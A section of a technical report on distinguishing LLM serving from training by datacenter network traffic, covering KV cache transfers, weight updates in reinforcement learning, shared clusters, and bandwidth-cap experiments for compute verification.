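Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, calculated the cache traffic from coding agents using the TraceLab records. The median step has 66,700 tokens of context, of which only 1,100 are new. On four H100 GPUs running Llama-3.1-70B, the prefill for such a step takes about 176 milliseconds. If the chosen decode server doesn't hold the earlier turns, all 22 GB of cache has to cross the network. For the transfer to finish within the prefill time, each GPU needs to send a median of 28.6 GB/s. A prefill pool that is busy with such requests 60% of the time would average around 17 GB/s per port. That is three quarters of the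 highest one-minute average on SAKURAONE's busiest port during training, a figure that counts traffic in both directions.

Reuse can also cut the traffic. If the decode server already holds the first $\lambda$ of the $\ell$ tokens, only

$$s\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\ell}\right)$$

has to cross the network. The llm-d software skips the parts that the decode server holds, and skips the transfer altogether if it holds everything.

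The routing rule largely determines how much of the cache is transferred. According to Yoon and Yu, Mooncake (the serving system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot) and DeepSeek choose the decode server by its current load and send it the whole cache at every turn. In llm-d runs with coding agents, about half of the cache on the decode servers had come from prefill servers. When Yoon and Yu modeled a service that keeps each session on one decode server, the earlier cache was missing on only 7.6% of turns. With the same users and model, transfer traffic could therefore be roughly ten times as high under one rule as under another.

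### What the traffic looks like

Each transfer belongs to one request. It starts during or just after the prefill, goes from one replica to another, and has a size set by the prompt. A 4,096-token prompt is about 16 kilobytes of text, but a 70-billion-weight model produces 1.34 GB of cache from it, some 80,000 times as much. An observer with flow records from both the frontend and the scale-out network could check whether large transfers follow uploads and whether longer prompts lead to larger transfers. Reused context would weaken the link between prompt length and transfer size, but large transfers would still follow uploads.

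Transfer sizes may also be regularly spaced, because serving engines manage the cache in blocks. In Ojewale's model a block holds 16 tokens, which is 5 MiB for Llama-3-70B. If the software sends whole blocks, the transfer sizes should be close to multiples of 5 MiB. Packet headers, retransmissions and the extra data after the last chunk would make the match inexact.

These transfers are easier to see when the ports carry little else. For a dense model whose tensor parallelism stays inside the server, they make up nearly all of the scale-out traffic. Prefill servers then mostly send and decode servers mostly receive, a pattern that can be seen even in one-minute counter readings. With large expert-parallel groups, the cache transfers are easy to miss. In the SGLang team's prefill test, they came to 3.5 GB/s per server, about 2% of the estimated expert traffic of at least 170 GB/s.

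Flow records are more useful in that case because they show connections between groups that don't exchange tokens. Such connections could suggest gradient synchronization between training replicas, but that sends similar amounts of data both ways, whereas a prefill group sends gigabytes to a decode group and gets only small messages back.

Several transfers can also reach the same decode server at once. If the scheduler always picks the least-loaded decode server, it may choose the same one for several prompts before that server's load figures are updated. Two transfers that could each fill the server's network port take twice as long when they share it. Such overlaps are more likely when many prefill servers feed a few decode servers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates that a cluster of 96 identical GPUs works best with 9 prefill replicas and 3 decode replicas for its long prompts and fairly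 short answers, whereas Ojewale's simulated cluster has 4 prefill and 12 decode replicas.

### How much congestion the transfers cause

Perplexity's measurements suggest that the network causes hardly any delay, but Yoon and Yu found longer delays in a production trace from Alibaba. They analyzed one application over a week, and in the median hour its average cache transfer time was 1.10 times its average prefill time. The difference from Perplexity's results may come from reused context, since Licker and colleagues timed prompts that the server computed in full. It could also come from slower links or from waiting. One application isn't enough to show how common such delays are.

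Part of the problem is how switches choose a path. In a typical data center, leaf switches connect the servers and spine switches connect the leaves, with several equal routes between any two leaves. A switch usually picks a route by hashing a packet's addresses and port numbers, which keeps each transfer on one route. Two large transfers can then share one spine while another is idle. Such a collision can last a long time. Lin and colleagues calculate that the cache for a 100,000-token prompt to Llama-3.1-405B is 48 GB and would fill a 400-gigabit link for 960 milliseconds.

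Lin and colleagues simulated collisions packet by packet on a small network. Eight prefill GPUs sent caches from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to eight decode GPUs through four spine switches, over 100-gigabit links. The spines had half the capacity needed for all eight GPUs to send at full speed. The caches ranged from 125 MB to 6.7 GB and averaged 1.6 GB. At 25 requests per second, about 80% of what the spines can carry, as many as 18 transfers shared some spines at once while other spines were lightly loaded. In ARK, their proposed method, each server announces the route it is using so that the others can avoid it. ARK cut the average transfer time by 27% and the average time to first token by about 13%. At one request per second, when transfers rarely overlap, it cut transfer time by only 2%.

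Yoon and Yu also found that collisions between transfers matter more than network capacity. They simulated clusters of 128 and 256 H100 GPUs running Llama-3.1-70B, with requests from real chat and coding traces and prefill times fitted to 33 measured runs. They compared ordinary switches with their proposed optical switch, which gives each transfer a private full-speed path. When ordinary switches assigned transfers to routes by hashing, up to 10.7 percentage points fewer agent requests met their latency target than with the optical switch. When switches steered traffic away from busy links, the gap was at most half a percentage point, even on a network with a third of full capacity. The simulated decode servers received data but did no computing, so the results cover the network and the first token but not the rest of the answer.

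Ojewale's scheduler, NetKV, chooses a decode server based on network distance and congestion as well as load and stored cache. In one of the paper's examples, a 10 GB cache can go to a nearby server that already holds half of it or to a distant one that holds 90%. The transfer takes 2.0 seconds to the nearby server and 0.4 seconds to the distant one, although heavier traffic on the long route would narrow the gap. In a simulation of 64 H100s with requests from Mooncake's traces, NetKV cut the average transfer time from 835 to 620 milliseconds compared with a tuned scheduler that ignored the network. The time to first token fell by 12% at normal load.

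These figures probably overstate the benefit for a modern cluster, because Ojewale assumed links of 100 gigabits per second within a rack and 25 between distant racks, and had the decode server wait for the full transfer after prefill. But on real machines, llm-d's developers cut the average time to first token from 1.16 to 0.33 seconds by having the router pair prefill and decode servers that were close on the network. As more operators adopt such routing, more caches will stay within a rack, and a tap higher up in the network will miss them.

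### Cache pools

Some operators keep old caches in a shared pool outside the GPUs, so any server can continue a conversation without recomputing its cache. The IETF's *Mooncake* slides show a pool spread over the main memory and solid-state drives of Moonshot AI's servers, which exchange the data by RDMA.

A cache pool makes the traffic less one-way. If a prefill server fetches a conversation's 22 GB cache from another machine and sends it to a decode server, its byte counters show about as much data received as sent. Flow records would still distinguish the two transfers, since the server receives from one machine and sends to another. Decode servers also send data if they save finished conversations to the pool.

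Pools can also produce traffic without a new request. A typical pool keeps recent caches in memory and moves older ones to cheaper storage. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PolarKV* that in a cloud this often means copying data between virtual machines over scarce, expensive network capacity. PolarKV, which Alibaba Cloud sells as a separate service, pairs each portion of memory with storage attached to the same virtual machine, so most of these moves stay off the network. In their tests, it cut the time to first token by up to 80%. Because the pool runs on cloud machines without GPUs, its traffic may appear on the frontend or storage network, where an observer could mistake it for ordinary file access.

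### Prefill in another data center

Smaller caches make it possible to run prefill and decode in different buildings. Many recent models use full attention in only a fraction of their layers, and the other layers keep a small state that doesn't grow with the prompt. *Prefill-as-a-Service* compares one such model, Ring-2.5-1T, with MiniMax-M2.5, which uses ordinary attention in every layer. With 32K-token prompts, 512 H200 GPUs would produce 3.8 terabits of cache per second running MiniMax-M2.5 and about 170 gigabits per second running Ring-2.5-1T, which combines a few compressed-attention layers with many fixed-state ones.

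The paper's case study uses an internal model with a trillion weights, whose cache is about 0.7 GB for a 32K-token prompt and 2.4 GB for a 128K-token one. A cluster of 32 H200 GPUs handles prefill for prompts with more than 19,400 new tokens, which are about half of all requests. It sends the caches over a 100-gigabit Ethernet link to a second cluster of 64 H20 GPUs, which handles prefill for the other prompts and all the decoding. The link would carry an average of 13 gigabits per second, a figure calculated from measured prefill speeds.

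An observer at the edge of the data center would then see the caches, which travel over TCP instead of RDMA and become north-south traffic. At 13 gigabits per second, 32 GPUs would send about 17 times as much data as the 256-GPU unit described earlier sends in streamed text. That is slightly more than a site would send by copying a 5-terabyte checkpoint elsewhere every hour. From volume alone, an observer could mistake the prefill site for a training site that backs up its checkpoints. The size and timing of individual transfers would distinguish them, because caches of one or two gigabytes would leave every second or so, while a checkpoint leaves in one long copy.

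### Different chips for each phase

In 2026, operators began to run the two phases on chips from different makers. Amazon (2026) announced in March that it would use its own Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras CS-3 systems for decode. The CS-3 is built around a single wafer-sized chip with very fast on-chip memory. On November 17, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reported that Cerebras had put a similar combination into production, with AMD GPUs for prefill. Cerebras's software moves the caches from the GPUs to the CS-3 systems over RDMA. On an endpoint serving the model GPT-OSS-120B, the combination gave five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3 systems alone. On December 1, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a version that uses NVIDIA GB300 racks for prefill.

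The transfers are easier to recognize when prefill and decode run on different types of chip, because the roles are fixed and the caches always flow from one type to the other. In a cluster of identical GPUs, an operator can switch a machine from prefill to decode as demand changes, which reverses its traffic. Transfers between different types of chip also have to cross a network that both can use, so they can't stay within NVLink. Gigabytes flowing steadily from GPUs to CS-3 systems would be strong evidence of serving, since a training run would have little reason to send data that way. NVIDIA notes that operators can move the GPUs between prompt processing and other workloads, so the GPUs may not always be used for serving.

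### What pretraining does instead

Ordinary pretraining has no cache to hand over. It runs each text through the model once, predicts every token in parallel and never goes on to decode. The keys and values are also out of date as soon as the optimizer changes the weights. Runs on very long texts sometimes split a text over several GPUs, which then pass keys and values to one another. But they do this within every layer, between the same GPUs and in the same amounts at each step. Ojewale draws the general contrast: training communication is periodic and known in advance, while cache transfers depend on which requests arrive and how long they are. (Reinforcement learning is an exception, because it generates text as part of training.)

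Several other large transfers could be mistaken for cache transfers. Serving machines load weights when they start, training runs write checkpoints, and reinforcement learning sends new weights to the machines that generate text. The software doesn't help tell them apart, because one library can handle several kinds of transfer. Perplexity uses the same library for KV caches and weight updates, and NVIDIA lists cache transfers, cache storage, weight loading and reinforcement learning updates as the main uses of its NIXL library.

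Cache transfers are easier to distinguish from weight copies and checkpoints by observing many transfers than by examining one. The weights of a given model take up the same number of bytes every time, and checkpoints usually follow a schedule. Cache transfers vary in size with the prompts, arrive irregularly and go to different decode servers as the scheduler selects them. An hour of flow records would normally be enough to show this. The test is less reliable for a batch job whose prompts are all about the same length, or for a very small deployment with one prefill server and one decode server.

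### Serving clusters without visible transfers

Many serving clusters run prefill and decode on the same GPUs, so they have no cache transfers between the two phases. This is the usual arrangement for small models and small deployments, and chunked prefill makes it workable for larger ones. A cluster that supports disaggregation may not use it for every request. Cardace's *Distributed Inference with llm-d and Kubernetes* describes a router that makes this choice for each request.

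Other clusters do move caches, but only within a server or rack, where a switch doesn't record the transfer. vLLM's example with eight AMD GPUs keeps both phases in one server, and a rack-scale system can hold a prefill group and a decode group on the same NVLink network. Kubernetes, a common cluster manager, can prevent the use of NVLink because it runs programs in isolated containers called pods. According to NVIDIA's guide, NVLink doesn't work between separate pods, so prefill and decode workers in different pods must use RDMA even if they share a server. Whether that traffic reaches a switch depends on how the server's network cards are set up.

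## Workloads that mix serving and training traffic, or resemble both

The comparisons so far apply to machines that only serve or only train, and have been doing so for a while. In practice, replicas start and stop, different kinds of jobs share machines, and reinforcement learning runs a serving engine as part of training. An observer could easily attribute the resulting traffic to the wrong kind of job.

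### Loading weights

A replica has to receive its weights before it can answer a request. As Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashBoot*, describe, this happens when an operator first deploys a model, adds replicas to meet demand, replaces a failed server, or brings back a model it had shut down to free the GPUs. A model of 671 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up

$$671 \times 10^9 \times 1\ \text{byte} = 671\ \text{GB}$$

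If the replica fits in one server with two 400-gigabit storage ports, like those on SAKURAONE, the transfer takes at least 6.7 seconds. During training, each replica of the same model sends 1.34 TB of gradients and receives as much at every step. If each step takes ten seconds, a serving replica would have to reload all its weights every 2.5 seconds to match that combined traffic. Loading also moves data only into the new replica.

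The burst may be slower and longer than the link speed suggests. Zhu and colleagues loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto four GPUs, each of which needed 217 GB. The hardware could have moved the data in 1.2 seconds, but common software took 45 to 67 seconds, even with the weights already in the server's main memory, because it handled tens of thousands of small pieces separately. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) puts loading at 5–11% of total start-up time, so a start-up is mostly quiet on the network.

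A training run that restarts after a failure also begins with a large read from storage. The checkpoint it reads is usually several times larger than the weights alone because it includes the optimizer's data. The run later writes new checkpoints back to storage.

New replicas can copy model weights from other servers instead of loading them from storage. In Zhu and colleagues' method, servers form a chain in which each one receives the weights from the server before it while passing them to the next. This loaded eight new replicas in about 0.32 seconds over NVLink. A server in the middle of the chain sends as much as it receives, as in a ring all-reduce, but the transfer ends after one model's worth of data has passed along the chain. On a rack-scale system, the copying never reaches the scale-out network.

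Some operators avoid the transfer by keeping the weights of idle models in each server's main memory. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese company Ant Group. The system restores GLM-5.2 on eight GPUs in about 4 seconds, compared with more than 4 minutes for a full start. In a replay of a week of requests to rarely used models, each GPU had to return to its original model about 99 times a day. Fetching 671 GB over the network each time would average 0.77 GB/s per replica, only about 0.3% of the gradient traffic above.

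### Generation inside reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve a model using its own attempts. In a stage called rollout, generation servers generate several answers to each of many problems. A program or another model scores the answers, and training servers use the scores to update the weights. The generation servers then receive the new weights for the next step.

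Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, measured generation at over 70% of the total time, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorHub*, write that it can exceed 90%. The generation servers run ordinary serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang. The developer of the Laguna models uses one inference system for customers, internal users, evaluations and reinforcement learning, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The traffic inside a generating replica therefore matches serving traffic in every respect described so far.

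Data also flows between the two groups of servers. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the samples sent to the training servers from the weights sent back. The samples are much smaller than the weights. Gao and colleagues profiled runs with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, and 2,048 answers of that length would take up about 260 MB at four bytes per token. The 32-billion-weight model in their tests takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per weight.

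### How large and how frequent the weight updates are

Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, give the shortest possible time for an update as

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{M}{B_T},\ \max_v \frac{M_v}{B_v}\right)$$

where $M$ is the size of the model, $B_T$ the combined sending rate of the training servers, $M_v$ the part of the model that generation server $v$ needs, and $B_v$ the rate at which that server can receive. Their largest test used Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights that takes up 2.05 TB at 16 bits. It had 32 training servers and 32 generation servers, each with 400 GB/s of network bandwidth. The training servers could send the whole model in 0.16 seconds. But each generation replica was spread over four servers, so every server had to receive about 0.51 TB, which takes 1.3 seconds. The measured time was 2.12 times the minimum, or about 2.7 seconds.

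Other recent systems are similarly fast when they have RDMA:

| System | Weights in the model | GPUs receiving them | Size of one copy | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licker and colleagues | 1 trillion | 128 | About 1 TB | 1.2 s |
| Jiang and colleagues' WeightBridge | 1 trillion | 256 | 2.05 TB | About 2.7 s |
| Ye and colleagues | 1 trillion (simulated) | 256 | 1.06 TB | 3.1 s |
| Hu and colleagues, over TCP | 106 billion | 64 | 212 GB | 45.6 s |

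Ye and colleagues, whose system runs in production at ByteDance, say that weight updates typically come every few to tens of minutes. In their test, each receiving GPU took in 66 GB at about 21 GB/s. If the next update came ten minutes later, a counter read once a minute would show about 1.1 GB/s of weight traffic in one reading and none in the next nine. Each generation replica would receive 1.06 TB over those ten minutes, while a replica in the 671-billion-weight training example would send 80 TB of gradients.

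Updates can still take up much of a job's time. Jiang and colleagues' WeightBridge paper reports a production job in which GPUs spent up to 27% of the time waiting for weights.

The updates also make traffic between replicas a less reliable sign of training. Replicas in ordinary serving have no reason to exchange data, but in WeightBridge the training servers send only one copy of the model, and the generation servers get the remaining copies from one another. With eight replicas, seven eighths of the 16.4 TB they receive comes from other generation servers. Flow records would show links between replicas, as they would for gradient synchronization, but these links would be busy for a few seconds every several minutes, while pretraining replicas exchange gradients every few seconds.

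### Sending only the changes

An update leaves most of a generation server's weights unchanged. The training software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights and sends the server a rounded 16-bit copy. Hu and colleagues found that a training step changed more than 99% of the precise values, but usually by so little that only about 0.6% of the rounded values changed. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that between 0.6% and 1.2% of the rounded values changed in six other models.

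A system can therefore send just the changed values and their positions. If a fraction $\rho$ of $N$ weights changes, and each change needs 2 bytes for the value and 4 for the position, the update takes up

$$\rho N (2 + 4)\ \text{bytes}$$

For DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights and $\rho = 0.77\%$, the weight update is 31 GB instead of 1,342 GB. With the 106-billion-weight model, Hu and colleagues' method cut the transfer time over TCP from 45.6 to 2.26 seconds. The method doesn't reduce gradient synchronization within the training group, which *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) treats as a separate channel.

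Small updates make it practical to put the generation servers far from the training cluster. Sending a full set of a trillion weights between two of Amazon's cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes, according to the NeMo-DCR paper. The coding company Cursor uploads only the changes to ordinary cloud storage after every training step, and the generation clusters download them from there, without a direct connection to the training cluster. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes these updates as a few gigabytes for a trillion-weight model. At 5 GB every ten minutes, the traffic would average 8 MB/s, less than a tenth of what the 256-GPU unit described earlier streams to users. At the edge of a generation site, it would look like a modest file download repeated at regular intervals.

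### Recognizing a generation cluster

In reinforcement learning, the load on the generation servers starts high, drops early, and stays low while a few long answers finish. Answers vary greatly in length, and in Gao and colleagues' tests three quarters of them finished within the first 30% of the generation stage. According to *When Shards Fly* (2026), the training and generation servers in a synchronous run then stop until every generation engine has the new weights. The cycle repeats with the next batch of problems.

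If a replica spans several servers, its internal traffic would follow this sawtooth. Ordinary monitoring can show a ten-minute cycle, but a decode step's cycle is too fast for it. The update may stand out as a pause in the traffic, because a large expert-parallel group can send more than 20 GB/s per GPU while it generates. In the Laguna system, each update also clears the KV cache. Conversations still in progress then need a new prefill, so unusually large messages should follow the pause.

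Many runs are asynchronous, so generation continues while the training servers work. Replicas may then fetch new weights at different times and always have more problems to work on, which flattens the sawtooth. They still receive new weights regularly and send samples to the training servers. Replacing the weights every few minutes would make little sense for customer-facing models.

Agentic training, in which the model practices using tools, adds traffic. Prefill accounted for 77–86% of the tokens in Gao and colleagues' runs because the model had to read the results of its actions. Some training tasks involve web browsing or other outside services, so even a cluster without users may have many small exchanges with outside systems. Flow records can help distinguish this traffic from serving, because users open connections to a serving cluster, while the programs in a training task open connections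 to outside sites.

### Both jobs on the same GPUs

Generation and training can also take turns on the same GPUs. Hu and colleagues note that the weights then usually stay within a server, so the large transfer between groups of servers disappears. In one example from *CTRL* (2026), training takes 39% of each step and switching takes 5%, which leaves 56% for generation. Switching took 1% to 21% in the paper's other measurements.

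An observer would instead see the traffic on the same ports change as the gradient exchange starts and stops. Counter readings can separate the two phases only if each phase lasts longer than the interval between readings. Ye and colleagues report a step of 68 seconds for a 9-billion-weight model with separate generation servers. If a run with CTRL's proportions had steps that short, training would take about 27 seconds of each step, and every one-minute reading would mix both phases.

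Newer systems make the boundary less distinct:

- *Let It Flow* (2025) starts each cycle with all GPUs generating. Once there are enough samples, some of them switch to training while the rest finish the remaining answers.
- *TIDE* (2026) lets GPUs that have run out of answers to generate start training early, and moves unfinished answers onto fewer machines.
- CTRL keeps both engines on every GPU. In a test on four H100s, this kept the GPUs active 96% of the time, compared with 83% when two GPUs generated and two trained.

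The first two methods change which GPUs generate and which train during a step. CTRL doesn't divide the GPUs between the two jobs, so a port counter records their combined traffic even at the shortest reading interval.

### Generation without outside users

Companies also run models to write training data, test new versions and power their own agents. These jobs produce the same kind of internal traffic as serving, but most of the text never leaves the data center.

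SAKURAONE's designers planned for data generation on up to 100 servers alongside two or three training jobs of 256 GPUs each, according to Konishi and colleagues. (The cluster has only 100 servers, so these would have to be peaks at different times.) The text itself would hardly register on the storage network. At the 14,800 output tokens per second that DeepSeek reports for one of its decode servers, 100 servers would write

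$$100 \times 14{,}800 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 5.9\ \text{MB/s}$$

which is less than a ten-thousandth of the file system's planned 100 GB/s. A cluster could therefore be generating data at full capacity with almost no traffic at its edge or to its storage.

Such a job also keeps its engines saturated and follows no daily cycle, so an observer relying on those two features would probably mistake it for training, even though its replicas don't exchange gradients.

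Evaluations are harder to tell from reinforcement learning because they also involve repeated weight transfers. For each training step that Cursor wants to test, its system moves GPUs to an evaluation deployment and copies the weights from that step to them, sometimes from another region. The model then works through a set of test problems. Training may continue without waiting for the results, so a delay at the evaluation site would not hold up the next weight update, whereas in synchronous reinforcement learning it would. Repeated deliveries of new weights still suggest that a training run is under way, possibly at another site.

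Internal agents are easier to recognize. If employees start most of the agents' requests, traffic on the serving machines' frontend ports should follow working hours.

### Clusters that change jobs or host many tenants

An operator that buys enough GPUs for peak traffic has spare capacity the rest of the time. In the 24-hour Microsoft trace that Gao and colleagues examined, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. A cluster sized for that minute would have about 41% of its capacity free on average, and more at night.

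Using that capacity for a large training run is awkward, because the run needs the same group of machines for hours and stops if one is removed. It also has to read a checkpoint every evening and write one every morning, so each change of job would produce traffic on the storage network. ROSE and ModelLess instead temporarily use serving GPUs for other generation work, which is easier to interrupt. In ModelLess, that work consists of batch requests, asynchronous requests and generation for reinforcement learning.

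These loans don't follow a simple day-and-night schedule. In Shi and colleagues' replay of traffic on 1,100 GPUs, half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, although 59% of the idle GPU time came in periods of more than an hour. Other work could in theory use about 38% of all GPU time, but under 8% with a four-minute restart, so operators need fast switching to make lending worthwhile. Around 3,000 GPUs in the fleet also had models deployed but received no valid user requests. An observer measuring only those GPUs would see little evidence of serving, even though the operator had set them aside for it.

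ROSE keeps a customer-facing model and a training model in the same GPU's memory and gives customers priority, so it doesn't have to wait for a GPU to become idle. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of production requests on eight GPUs running a small model, the GPUs' compute units were busy only 18.9% of the time, which left room for the second job. The serving cluster may be in a different data center from the training cluster. ROSE sends only the changed weights, which took under 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. A day of measurements at such a serving cluster would show traffic from real users with a daily cycle and no gradient synchronization, even though the machines were also doing part of a training run.

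When a port carries both serving and training traffic, its average rate can describe neither job. For example, a port that averages 1 GB/s during 16 hours of serving and 15 GB/s during 8 hours of training has a daily average of 5.7 GB/s. Adding up traffic across ports can also hide the mix. If a third of the servers train and the rest serve, the cluster's total might resemble that of a single moderately busy job.

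Shared clusters are common. Version 1.0 of llm-d (2026) added features for serving several tenants with competing priorities, and *JigsawRL* (2026) runs several users' reinforcement learning jobs together on the same GPUs. Even SAKURAONE, which Konishi and colleagues studied while a single project had exclusive use of it, ran many different jobs. Most jobs were small, but a few large ones used most of the GPU time, and the balance shifted toward medium-sized jobs as the project went on. Observing the cluster briefly could therefore give a misleading picture of its use over the year, and counting jobs would understate the share of large training runs.

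Flow records solve much of this problem when each server runs one job at a time, because the observer can group the servers that exchange data and examine each group separately. When two jobs share a server, their traffic has the same addresses, but a packet tap may still separate them because every RDMA packet includes a number that identifies its connection.

### Measurement errors and mixed work

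Weight loading misleads only observers who measure too briefly, since a few more minutes would show whether the burst repeats. Averaging a day's traffic from a cluster that changes jobs, or combining the traffic of several tenants, is also a measurement error. In both cases, each server does one kind of work at a time, which more frequent readings or separate figures for each group of servers would show. Offline generation is technically serving, because the weights stay fixed. An observer who calls it training has relied too heavily on the absence of users and the steady load.

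Reinforcement learning is different because better measurements would not settle whether to call it serving or training. A generation server computes no gradients and runs the same software as a customer-facing server, but the training run cannot continue without its outputs. If generation takes 70–90% of a run's time, most of the run is inference. An inspector at one of Cursor's generation sites could correctly report that no machine there was updating weights and still miss that the site was helping to train a model.

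A GPU shared in the way ROSE proposes can't be classified as only serving or only training, because it may serve a customer's request and produce training data within the same second. An observer can still ask where the weights come from, how often they change, and where the generated text goes. The answers describe the whole job, and they may depend on traffic at a second site that the observer cannot measure.

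## Experiments on separating serving from training

Most published measurements cover either serving or training. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran both on the same machines to test whether traffic volume between servers is enough to tell the two workloads apart. Aaron Scher, who had proposed a bandwidth cap with Thiergart, supervised the project.

### The two-node experiment

The cluster consisted of two Azure servers with two A100 GPUs each. Inside a server, the GPUs exchanged data at about 32 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers, without RDMA. The workloads were:

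- **Training.** Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model each trained across all four GPUs. Both runs used fully sharded data parallelism.
- **Training with rare synchronization.** In a method called DiLoCo, each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps before the two combined their results.
- **Text serving.** vLLM ran Llama 2 70B on one server and wrote answers of up to 1,024 tokens.
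- **Image and video generation.** Stable Diffusion XL produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 produced five-second videos.

A small program on each server recorded byte and packet counts every 15 seconds. The main comparison averages about 20 of these readings over five minutes.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 GB/s, sustained |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
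| Text serving | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Loading a model | A brief spike above 1 MB/s |

Ordinary training moved about 100,000 times as much data between the servers as text serving did. DiLoCo cut the total for a run from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still thousands of times the average rate of text serving.

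Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose one alert when traffic stays above 1 MB/s and another when it exceeds 2 GB in an hour, an average of 0.56 MB/s. An operator could also cap traffic at 1 MB/s. The ordinary training run would then need about 116 days to move its 10 TB, instead of less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s.

Loading a model exceeds the same limit. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 2 70B is 140 GB, which would take 39 hours to transfer at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, judging total traffic over a longer period, or sending weights through a trusted server that checks them first. Loading also moves data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from training.

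The image test came close to the limit with only one request every two seconds. Doubling the request rate would probably have pushed its peaks to 1.4 MB/s. A cap of 1 MB/s therefore suits this small cluster under light load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a real limit should depend on the request rate and the size of the outputs.

### The estimate for large models

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compare training and serving for DeepSeek-R1 to argue that the gap also exists at full scale. The training figure is the gradient exchange calculated at the start of this report, about $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ bytes per second.

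For serving, they assume a unit of 72 GPUs, 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token:

$$72 \times 10{,}000 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s}$$

They round these to $10^{11}$ and $10^6$ bytes per second, again a ratio of 100,000. This matches the experiment partly by coincidence, because the experiment involved training a far smaller model and serving far fewer users.

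Two bytes per token is enough for a compressed token number. If all the tokens are output and each takes the 250 bytes used earlier for a streamed token and its packaging, the 72 GPUs would send 180 MB/s, and the ratio would fall from 100,000 to about 1,500. The original estimate is closer if a gateway outside the unit adds the packaging.

The training figure could also be lower, because it assumes that the 72 GPUs hold a complete replica, and a training replica may be spread over many more. With 1,024 GPUs per replica, each group of 72 would handle only its share of the gradients, or about 19 GB/s in both directions combined. That is still about 100 times the streamed text, and any pipeline or expert traffic that crosses the boundary would add to it. Even under assumptions that narrow the gap, training and serving traffic at the edge of a serving unit therefore differ by a large factor,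 though one nearer to 100 or 1,000 than 100,000.

### Where the boundary runs

Every model that Sarbakysh and Moskvin served fitted on one server, so the link between the servers carried no tensor-parallel traffic, expert exchange or KV cache transfers. One of their graphs labels the text test "distributed inference", but the replica was not split across servers, and the 10 kB/s was probably requests, answers and background traffic.

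Large services often have to send model traffic between servers. The table uses figures from earlier sections to show how much a serving cluster would send across different boundaries.

| Boundary around | Traffic sent across it |
|---|---|
| A whole 72-GPU serving unit, at two bytes per token | 1.4 MB/s |
| The same unit, streaming each token separately | 180 MB/s |
| One server in a four-server pipeline (Llama 3.1 405B) | 42 MB/s |
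| One prefill server (Llama-3-70B, 4,096-token prompts) | 7.2 GB/s |
| One of four servers sharing every layer (Llama 3.1 405B) | 10.6 GB/s |
| One server in the SGLang team's expert-parallel decode group | About 200 GB/s |

The last three rows describe serving, yet their traffic exceeds what Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured in training. A cap of 1 MB/s on each server would make those three deployments unusable, and even the traffic in the first row is slightly above it. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that complete serving units exchange little data with one another, while training replicas exchange a lot.

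To use this difference, an observer has to find out how large a serving unit is. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that eight replicas of a trillion-weight model would fit in a handful of racks, and assumes 8,000 racks for training a model of that size. But a serving unit can be larger than one server. Singhania and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B on up to 128 GPUs in 32 servers. In DeepSeek's published layout, one prefill group and one decode group together occupy 176 GPUs in 22 servers. Every KV cache would cross a boundary placed between those two groups.

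Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge most of these limitations. They describe their cluster as unrealistic because it ran small models, used few kinds of parallelism and did not account for serving techniques such as KV caching. They also excluded the small experiments that take up much of developers' computing time. Reinforcement learning and methods that train only a small fraction of the weights remain open questions. The monitoring software ran on machines that the operator controlled, so the operator could have changed the readings.

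### Fixed sets

A bandwidth limit works best if the boundary is part of the data center's design. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to one another but no easy way to join other groups. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same arrangement as a predefined pod. Bandwidth within a pod is high enough for tensor and expert parallelism, but bandwidth between pods is too low to combine many of them for a large training run.

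Scher and Thiergart argue that dozens to low hundreds of chips are enough for efficient inference, while large training runs use thousands. They suggest physical inspections and continuous camera monitoring to confirm that nobody adds faster links between pods. They rate the feasibility of limiting link speeds this way as high and expect development to take one to two years.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives a more detailed design. It treats one rack of 72 GPUs as the pod and caps its average traffic over a minute at 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, so short bursts can exceed the cap. Lucid estimates that a busy pod would receive 5–6 MB/s of text, including packaging, or 30–60 MB/s with many images, and would send 1–2 MB/s of text.

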